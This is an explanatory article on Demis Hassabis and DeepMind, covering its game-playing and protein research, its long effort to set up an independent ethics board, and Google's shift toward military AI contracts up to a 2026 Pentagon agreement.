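# "The superhero of artificial intelligence": the Guardian's 2016 profile of Demis Hassabis

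## The February 2016 profile and DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence

In "The superhero of artificial intelligence: can this genius keep it in check?", the journalist Clemency Burton-Hill profiled Demis Hassabis, the British scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London. *Demis Hassabis*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the profile to 16 February 2016 and lists it under The Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. At the time, Google owned DeepMind, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo was about three weeks away from a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. In the subtitle, Burton-Hill (2016) presented Hassabis as the leader of a Google project to build software "more powerful than the human brain" and asked what this would mean for the future of humankind.

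This account of the profile relies on other writers' summaries and quotations of it. The fullest is *The Superhero of Artificial Intelligence* from getAbstract, a service that condenses books and articles. The profile it describes is warm. Hassabis's employees call him a "visionary" manager, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, ranks him among the cleverest people alive, and Hassabis himself comes across as modest and friendly. He also suspects that he talked the physicist Stephen Hawking out of his reservations about AI in a single meeting, though the summary doesn't include Hawking's side. The getAbstract reviewer still found Hassabis convincing, and took his answer to the headline's question to be that there was little to worry about.

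The label was still in use five years later, when AI Magazine's *Demis Hassabis* (2021) printed "Superhero of AI" beside his job title but left out the Guardian's question about keeping AI in check.

Hassabis was born in London in 1976 and reached master standard at chess at 13. At 17 he co-designed Theme Park, a computer game in which the player runs an amusement park. He then studied computer science at Cambridge, ran his own games studio until 2005, and completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2009. His best-known finding from those years was that patients who could not remember their past properly because of damage to the brain's hippocampus also could not imagine themselves in new situations.

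In 2010 Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a fellow researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, a family friend. Its mission, as quoted in AI Magazine, was "solving intelligence" and then using intelligence "to solve everything else". Google bought the company in 2014. It reportedly paid $625 million and promised to set up an ethics board.

The intelligence in that slogan is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across the full range of mental tasks. DeepMind's founders used nearly the same definition on Google's blog in March 2016, and added that they were "still a long way" from such a machine. Their main tool was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by rules that people had written, whereas a reinforcement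 learner starts with a score to raise and has to find out by playing what raises it.

### Atari games from the screen alone

DeepMind gave its first demonstration in December 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a neural network trained to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The researchers called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. It took in the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and produced one number for every possible joystick action. The researchers did not tell it which pixels were the ball and which were the bat.

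The Q stands for the quantity that the network estimates. Q(s, a) is the total reward a player can still expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1. With correct Q-values, a player could play well just by choosing the action with the highest value in each situation. But nobody has the correct values at the start, and a good move may take thousands of steps to produce a reward.

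Q-learning, an older method that DQN builds on, deals with this by using one estimate to correct another. After each action the algorithm computes a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in it. If the game has ended, the target is simply r. Suppose the network's current estimate of a move's value is 4. The player makes the move and earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the error is 5.95 − 4 = 1.95. Training then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the square of this error, which moves the estimate from 4 towards 5.95. Over millions of such corrections, the value of a reward spreads back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

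The weak point is that the 5 is also a guess. Researchers before DeepMind had found that when a neural network produced the guesses, errors in one could feed into the next until the values became absurd. Consecutive screens are also nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order learns from a very unbalanced sample. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept a memory of the most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32 from it, a technique called experience replay. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) drew on Hassabis's field, neuroscience, and compared the technique to the way the hippocampus rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest and sleep. They reported that DQN's performance fell severely when the team switched replay off.

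In 2013 DQN beat an expert human player on three of the seven games. On Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN averaged 168 points to the human's 31. On Seaquest, a submarine game, it averaged 1,705 to the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues wrote that DQN did badly on some games because those games require long-term strategy.

The paper that made DQN famous appeared in Nature in February 2015 and extended the test to 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN did better than earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them, and that on more than half it reached over 75% of the level of a professional games tester. On this scale, random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, so the 2013 averages for Breakout and Seaquest come to about 560% and 6%. DeepMind described the overall result as comparable to the human's. That is reasonable for the whole collection,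 but DQN did not reach 75% on as many as 24 games. On Breakout, it found that it could dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks, a trick that good human players know.

### AlphaGo

Go was a harder target because the score comes only at the end and the number of possible games is enormous. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives rough figures of 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. No computer can examine every continuation, so a program has to consider fewer moves at each turn and stop searching before the game ends. AlphaGo had a neural network for each task.

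The policy network takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. The team first trained it to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it was right 57% of the time. The previous best was 44%. They then improved a copy by reinforcement learning, having it play against its own earlier versions with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

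The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner. So the team had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two networks. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by simulating many lines of play, each in four steps.

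1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. A move with P = 0.4 has a bonus proportional to 0.4 before its first visit and to 0.1 after its third, so an early favourite loses its advantage unless its results are good.
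2. At the edge of the tree the program adds a new position and asks the policy network for the probabilities of the moves from there.
3. It evaluates the new position twice, once with the value network and once by playing the game out to the end with a fast and much cruder policy. It then mixes the two verdicts. An equal mix worked best.
4. It passes the result back up the tree and updates the average of every move along the way.

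When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, played Fan Hui, the European champion, in private in London and won 5–0. No program had beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap before, and many experts had expected it to take another decade. DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, about three weeks before Burton-Hill's profile came out.

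AlphaGo won the match against Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul that March. In the second game it played a move that, according to DeepMind, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Lee won the fourth game with a move that was equally unlikely by DeepMind's figures.

### How general were the methods?

DeepMind cared little about Go or Breakout for their own sake. In *AlphaGo*, his announcement of the victory over Fan Hui, Hassabis (2016) called the program's methods "general-purpose" and hoped that they might one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of disease. The argument from games to AGI depends on that word, which can mean two different things. A training method is general if it works on many tasks, with fresh training for each. A trained system is general if it can do many tasks itself, as a person can, and this is the kind of generality that AGI in DeepMind's sense requires.

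DQN used the same network design and almost the same settings for every game, which was new and impressive. But the team trained it from scratch for each game, and a network that had mastered Breakout was no use at Pong.

AlphaGo in 2016 was even narrower. It started from human games and still depended on them after later training. Silver and colleagues found that the network trained only to imitate human moves worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained further through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The simple policy AlphaGo used to play games out to the end also relied on small board patterns specific to Go. At that point, the claim of generality was a forecast about what the methods could become.

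The forecast turned out to be a good one for games. DeepMind stopped training on human games in 2017, first for Go alone and then, with AlphaZero, for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program only the rules of each game and had it learn by playing itself, starting from random moves. In chess it passed Stockfish, a world-champion program full of hand-tuned knowledge, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the practice games. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish and only eight of 100 against Elmo, the champion shogi program. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. However, the team trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that played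 chess could not play Go.

AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search used them to work out which position follows a move. Most problems outside board games don't come with a set of rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, dropped this requirement too. Their system, MuZero, turns the board or screen into an internal list of numbers. It learns to predict how the list will change after a possible move, what reward will follow, which moves look good next and how the game will probably turn out. The tree search then runs on these predictions in place of the real game. The training requires the internal numbers only to produce accurate predictions, not to reproduce the actual board.

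MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games without being given the rules, and on 57 Atari games it beat the best previous system on 42. One algorithm now covered DeepMind's work on both board games and Atari games, which is strong evidence that the approach was general.

The evidence for a general system is much weaker. MuZero learned one game at a time, and every game had a clear score, which few problems in ordinary life do. It also needed far more practice than the human expert in DeepMind's 2013 comparison, who had played each game for around two hours. MuZero's strongest Atari results took 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at the console's 60 frames a second. A version that needed less data took 200 million frames, or about 39 days.

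### Proteins and language models

The best evidence for the second half of the mission, using intelligence to solve everything else, comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and predicting it from the chain alone had been an open problem for about 50 years. DeepMind's AlphaFold took part in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. At CASP14, in November 2020, the second version of AlphaFold reached a median score of 87 out of 100 on the hardest class of proteins, up from below 60 for the first version, which had won the contest two years earlier. The organisers declared the problem essentially solved. DeepMind later published predicted structures for about 200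 million proteins, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Pioneer of artificial intelligence technology and challenging domains* lists the prize among Hassabis's honours.

AlphaFold is a great scientific achievement, but it doesn't fit the slogan well. The plan was to solve intelligence first and apply it afterwards. AlphaFold is a specialised system that its designers built around what biologists know about proteins. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, rather than by trial and error. AlphaFold shows that DeepMind could use machine learning to succeed on an important problem well before anyone had AGI, but it doesn't show whether a general intelligence would then solve "everything else".

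The kind of generality that DQN and MuZero lacked came mostly from large language models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. These models first learn to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of human writing. A single trained network can then translate, write programs, explain a contract and work through a proof without new training for each task. The models acquired this breadth without a game score, but they relied on human examples on a vastly larger scale than AlphaGo had. DeepMind had worked hard to remove that reliance between AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

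Reinforcement learning still plays a large part. Developers use it after the first stage of training, rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, for correct solutions to mathematical problems or for programs that run. DeepMind used the same order for AlphaGo in 2016, training it first to imitate people and then to improve by trial and error. Some of the people are the same as well. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was second author on the 2013 Atari paper, took over the development of Gemini in August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

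## The ethics board and the attempt to make DeepMind independent

The public learned of the ethics board from press reports in the days after the January 2014 sale, as Google had not announced it. According to these reports, DeepMind had insisted on the board. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what could worry DeepMind enough to demand one. They couldn't tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction, and they attributed much of the gossip about Google's plans to the lack of information. Later in 2014 Hassabis was still putting the board together, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*.

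Accounts of the promise differ on how separate the board would be from Google, which became important later. *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, an interview published by Executive Functions, describes the condition of the sale as an oversight committee separate from Google's corporate leadership. Two years after the sale, Hassabis described an internal board.

He did so in January 2016, at the press conference on AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, when the Guardian asked whether he would make any information about the board public. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," Hassabis replied, adding that the board was internal. The Guardian had repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google such questions since the sale. In January 2017 it reported, in an article that a blog copied in *Deep Mind* (2018), that this was still the only answer it had on the record. DeepMind had not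 disclosed who sat on the board or what they discussed, and would not confirm that they had ever formally met.

An article from spring 2016, excerpted in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial* (2016), described the ethics board's members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. Hassabis expected to disclose their names "shortly", but he did not.

DeepMind was willing to name the people who checked its work with hospitals, but not the people who were supposed to watch over AGI. When it founded its medical division, DeepMind Health, in February 2016, the month of Burton-Hill's profile, it announced a panel of outsiders to review the division's work. The annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) lists eight members, including Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament.

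In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics & Society. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work. The unit, which was easy to confuse with the promised ethics board, studied the effects of AI and had no control over DeepMind's technology. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted that the ethics board's members and what they discussed were still unknown.

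### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind had in fact held a safety board meeting in August 2015, five months before Hassabis's statement, at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, but the meeting reached no conclusions. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis, describes it in his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

In December 2015 Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a laboratory founded to compete with Google and DeepMind. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans in August and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. Musk was an odd choice of overseer because he had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and, according to Mallaby, was still bitter a year later that it had turned him down.

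This board was probably not the one that Hassabis called internal in January 2016, since two of its members, Musk and Hoffman, worked for neither Google nor DeepMind. In the spring of 2016 Hassabis also distinguished the internal board from a similar external one that he was trying to convene, which several computing companies would share. Most likely there were two bodies: a safety board with outsiders, which made no progress after the SpaceX meeting, and an internal board that replaced it. Alternatively, a single board may have lost its outside members after OpenAI was founded. In either case, the board that was "progressing very well" in 2016 had no independent members that anyone could name.

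In 2019, the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that DeepMind and Google had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarised his findings. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Hodson could not establish who sat on the board, but all three founders were rumoured to be members, which fits an internal body much better than the gathering at SpaceX.

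A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had apparently agreed that the most valuable thing its subsidiary might ever make would, in effect, belong to a committee. The claim that the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing comes from an unnamed person familiar with the deal. The board's power would also begin only once AGI existed, and people have argued for years over what would count as AGI. Neither AlphaGo nor anything else DeepMind made in those years was AGI, so a board with this mandate could exist, and even meet, without ever making a decision that mattered.

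### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders wanted something firmer. *Book review* takes from Mallaby's history the impression that Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to make Google agree to an ethics and safety board. The timing seemed good because Google had reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, which was meant to hold a collection of more or less separate businesses. DeepMind code-named its talks with Google about independence and outside oversight Project Mario.

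In Mallaby's account, the central proposal was a nine-member board for DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Decisions would need five votes, so if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed and each side's members voted together, either side would need two of the independents to win. Alphabet could no longer give DeepMind an order and expect compliance, and DeepMind could not ignore Alphabet either.

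In 2016 the talks got as far as a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before a binding contract is written. Then Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected. His objection is understandable, since he was telling investors and staff that Google would become an "AI-first" company, and the plan would have reduced his control over the best-known AI laboratory in the world. The reviewer of Mallaby's book describes considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017 and thought that Pichai underestimated what AI would become. But Pichai could have wanted DeepMind's researchers working on Google's products whether or not he believed in AGI.

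DeepMind's leaders then prepared to leave. They collected $5 billion in pledges from outside investors, including $1 billion from Hoffman, who had backed OpenAI after attending the SpaceX meeting.

The pledges made the threat credible, but it would still have been hard to carry out. Alphabet owned DeepMind, so the founders could resign and invite their colleagues to follow, but they could not take the company with them. They would also have needed a new supply of computing power, and access to Google's was a main reason for the sale in 2014, so they had much more to gain from a friendly separation than from a walkout.

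DeepMind hoped to become a "global interest company", the phrase it used for a company that would serve the interests of the world at large and not only those of its shareholders. No such category exists in British or American law. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the founders had considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build.

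By 2018 there was a second term sheet, under which Alphabet would provide $15 billion over ten years. That is $1.5 billion a year, well over twice DeepMind's 2018 loss of about $570 million, and three times the total that outside investors had pledged. The deal would have given DeepMind both Google's money and considerable independence from Google.

The deal collapsed before it became a binding contract. *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* dates Hassabis's campaign from 2016 to 2019, but Olson reports that DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had called off the talks. The two dates are compatible if serious bargaining was over by 2019 and the talks formally ended two years later. Other events support the earlier date. Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in the summer of 2019 and moved to Google at the end of that year, just as Pichai also became chief executive of Alphabet.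 According to Olson, Hassabis told staff in 2021, seven years after the sale, that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, and that most of its members would be senior Google executives, although the board was supposed to be independent of Google's leadership.

### Why the talks failed

Alphabet held legal control of DeepMind throughout. The health panel's 2018 report describes DeepMind as a separate legal entity within the Alphabet group, which makes it sound more independent than it was. Under British company law, a shareholder with most of the votes can remove a company's directors, so the 3-3-3 board would have been safe only if Alphabet had also signed away its right to dismiss the members. DeepMind was asking Alphabet to give up power voluntarily and still fund the company.

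Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could have forced the matter through because their special shares gave them a majority of the votes at Alphabet. The reviewer of Mallaby's book thought the founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai did but were no longer active enough in the company to counter him.

The two sides also wanted different things. DeepMind wanted Google's money and computers, and a guarantee that Google could not decide alone what to do with AGI. Google wanted the research and found more and more uses for it, such as cutting the energy bills of its data centres and adjusting the brightness of Android phones. Each successful use gave Google another reason to keep DeepMind inside the company.

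The independent directors would have held the deciding votes on the 3-3-3 board, and Mallaby cites the health panel in explaining why Google distrusted outside directors. DeepMind had invited respected people to examine its work, and they did so in public when its handling of British patient records was already a scandal. The panel could only publish criticism, but an independent director could have helped to outvote Alphabet. Within four months of the SpaceX meeting, two of the outsiders whom DeepMind had trusted with its plans were funding a competitor, which was another warning to Google.

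In March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI that was to have eight members and meet four times that year. The members named in Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the diplomat William Burns. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that Google cancelled the council after little more than a week amid a controversy over some of the members. This came too late to explain why Google had resisted independent directors in 2016, but it is unlikely to have made the idea more attractive in the last phase of the talks.

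Google's distrust was partly reasonable, since outside directors can have conflicts of interest, know too little about the business or enjoy publicity too much. But large companies routinely deal with these problems by choosing directors carefully, binding them to confidentiality and making them declare their interests. Careful selection couldn't remove the objection that independent directors might disagree with Google, but the purpose of the proposal was to let them do so.

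### Trust and governance

Hassabis now thinks that trust inside the company matters more than governance structures. That is a convenient conclusion for someone who spent years trying to get a structure and failed, but there is evidence for it. OpenAI had the kind of arrangement DeepMind wanted, a nonprofit board with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A board's legal powers may be worth little if it can't keep the support of the staff and access to money and computers. A scientist whom the chief executive trusts may be able to stop more bad decisions than such a board, just by calling the chief executive.

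Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied in 2026 that trust is not governance. Trust is an expectation about how particular people will behave, while governance determines what happens if they behave otherwise or are replaced. Hassabis may well have been able to trust Pichai, and the staff to trust Hassabis, but none of them could pass that trust on to a successor. The public had even less basis for trust, because it had no part in the discussions and had been waiting since 2014 to learn who was on the ethics board.

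An episode from the same year supports Kirsch. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety there, describes writing a proposal for terms that Google could offer the Pentagon before the two signed their 2026 agreement on classified military networks. He writes that experts on military and surveillance law praised the proposal. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign at all. Turner resigned over the outcome, and this is his own account. He had the direct access to a chief executive who took safety seriously that Hassabis's view recommends, but it made no difference. A formal right of review would at least have entitled him to an answer.

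I think Kirsch has the stronger argument, because the failure at OpenAI shows that a board needs more than legal power, not that a company is safer without a board.

### Safety review today and the reorganisation of August 2026

Internal bodies now review safety at Google DeepMind, and the company described two of them in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams. Its chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the head of responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems.

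Their most concrete powers come from the Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that Google DeepMind first published in 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for example by substantially helping with a cyberattack. Staff regularly test models for signs that they are approaching a threshold. If a model reaches one, the developers must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that their precautions reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company may release the model to the public only after an internal governance body finds that argument adequate. The February 2025 version of the framework named the two councils and a Google compliance council as bodies that could approve the plans for dealing with such a model.

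This is more than the 2016 ethics board is known to have had. The thresholds are public and apply to models well short of AGI, and a refusal would delay a product. But the reviewers work for the company whose product they review, and Google wrote the framework and can change it. Nobody in the process has a role like that of the three independent members of the 3-3-3 board.

DeepMind has also become less separate as a company. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. In its company statement for that year, DeepMind reported that other Alphabet companies directly employed all its staff. Its management gave Alphabet's board information on research collaborations and compliance, and shared it with DeepMind's own directors.

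On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the laboratory. In his note to staff, Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Nolan reported the same day that Hassabis also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

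Google presented the change as an expansion of Hassabis's role that would let him concentrate on science and long-term strategy. Hassabis likewise said he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, saw a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They thought the laboratory was losing some of its independence and becoming a more ordinary part of Google. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

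A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google also had commercial reasons for a change. Gemini 3.5 Pro, then its next flagship model, had missed several release dates, and prominent researchers had left for competitors. Both descriptions can be true. Kavukcuoglu is a DeepMind veteran and may well protect its research, but he would do so as a Google executive under Pichai, with as much autonomy as Pichai allows.

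## The ban on military use, from the 2014 sale to the 2026 Pentagon agreement

DeepMind's founders reportedly made the 2014 sale conditional on an ethics board and on keeping their technology away from the military. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, which Hassabis's laboratory develops, on its classified networks.

Neither company has published the text of the condition, and descriptions of it differ. The broadest comes from Hassabis himself, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as ruling out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Perrigo's Time interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025), describes a pledge covering "military or weapons purposes". The narrowest, "no weapons applications", is third-hand, since it comes from TBPN Digest's summary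 of an interview with Mallaby (2026).

The wording matters because a ban on weapons applications would still let an army use DeepMind's software to schedule truck repairs, whereas a ban on military purposes would not. Adding intelligence purposes to the ban would also prevent DeepMind from helping a spy agency sort intercepted messages.

A condition of this kind almost certainly existed. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on this term, which Perrigo said was in a contract Hassabis signed in 2014. Hassabis denied compromising but did not dispute that the contract existed.

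### Project Maven and the commitments of 2018

Google's first public dispute over military AI concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. Fortune (2026) describes this analysis as part of choosing targets. According to TechSpot, more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract in 2018 and at least 13 resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

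Google then published its AI Principles, which included a list of "Applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out weapons whose main purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". *Why I Left Google DeepMind* says the Principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion military contract later that year.

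The Principles were much narrower than the condition Hassabis described. Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) wrongly describes the section as one that "prohibited military use".

Also in 2018, DeepMind signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human making the decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised the pledge. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed personally, as did Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers. The pledge does not cover missiles that a person aims and fires, but it is demanding on autonomous weapons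 because it also rules out supporting them, which a company can do without building them.

### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the Principles with a shorter set that dropped the list of applications the company would not pursue. The new set has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, according to Fortune (2025).

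The announcement did not mention weapons or surveillance. It committed Google to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to judging each project by "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". Google would also consider whether a customer needed custom research or only widely available general-purpose technology.

Hassabis gave his reasons to Axios the same month. He said that only a few companies had such technology when Google wrote the old Principles, but now there were "tons of models available". He also thought that democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited", especially in defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks that used AI. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them.

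### The Pentagon agreement

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork on the contracts, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four contracts also provided for the companies and the military to share information with each other.

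The Pentagon demanded more in a memo of 9 January 2026, which gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI signed an agreement and said it protected the same limits, although some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

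Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its existing contract. The deal's best-known term allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a report in The Information that relied on one unnamed person and was relayed by Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI and xAI also have agreements for classified work. Google reportedly has no veto over how the military uses the models, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026).

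According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), Google's published position is that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement reportedly uses "should not" too, but Turner, who had been trying to stop the deal, points out that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. In a contract, "should not" normally expresses a preference rather than the duty created by "shall not". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) calls Google's terms more permissive than OpenAI's.

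The contracts Biddle obtained can't settle the matter because they include OpenAI's paperwork for classified networks but not Google's, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September 2026.

Google would probably struggle to monitor compliance even with stricter terms. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that the agreement included access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Ordinarily, those requests go to the provider's computers, where the provider can check them for misuse. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner guesses that the Pentagon's version runs on servers inside an isolated military network, so Google would see none of the requests. His guess seems plausible, since the Pentagon is unlikely to send classified plans to a commercial data centre.

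In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Its 2025 announcement distinguished between custom and general-purpose technology, which would explain why it rejected the drone work but accepted the Pentagon agreement. That distinction would also allow Google to supply a general-purpose model that someone else then builds into a drone.

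### Opposition inside Google

More than 560 employees published a letter to Pichai on the day Google signed the agreement, asking him to refuse all classified military work. News of the agreement followed within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter later passed 600 signatures, only about an eighth as many as the Maven petition had.

Turner had concluded months earlier that Google would ignore petitions and not care much if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but he thought it would care about losing Dean, by then its chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. In late February he gathered about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff on a petition asking Dean to act. In March he persuaded Dean to sign a court brief by AI professionals in support of Anthropic. The New York Times reported that employees' signatures on the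 brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google.

Turner's 25-page proposal, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, was meant to give Dean something specific to demand. It would have barred targeting without human control and the mass profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would choose a seven-member body to review contracts. Google's cloud division, which sells to the military, would have two of the seats, and the body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Managers could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have to disclose this.

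The proposal was modest and would have left the final decision with Google. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body when he and Turner had lunch on 17 March. The policy staff's deputies liked the plan but told Turner in April that an answer would take months. Turner left Google on 9 June. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean left in August to start a company in which Google will invest. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with Dean's 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence linked it to the Pentagon.

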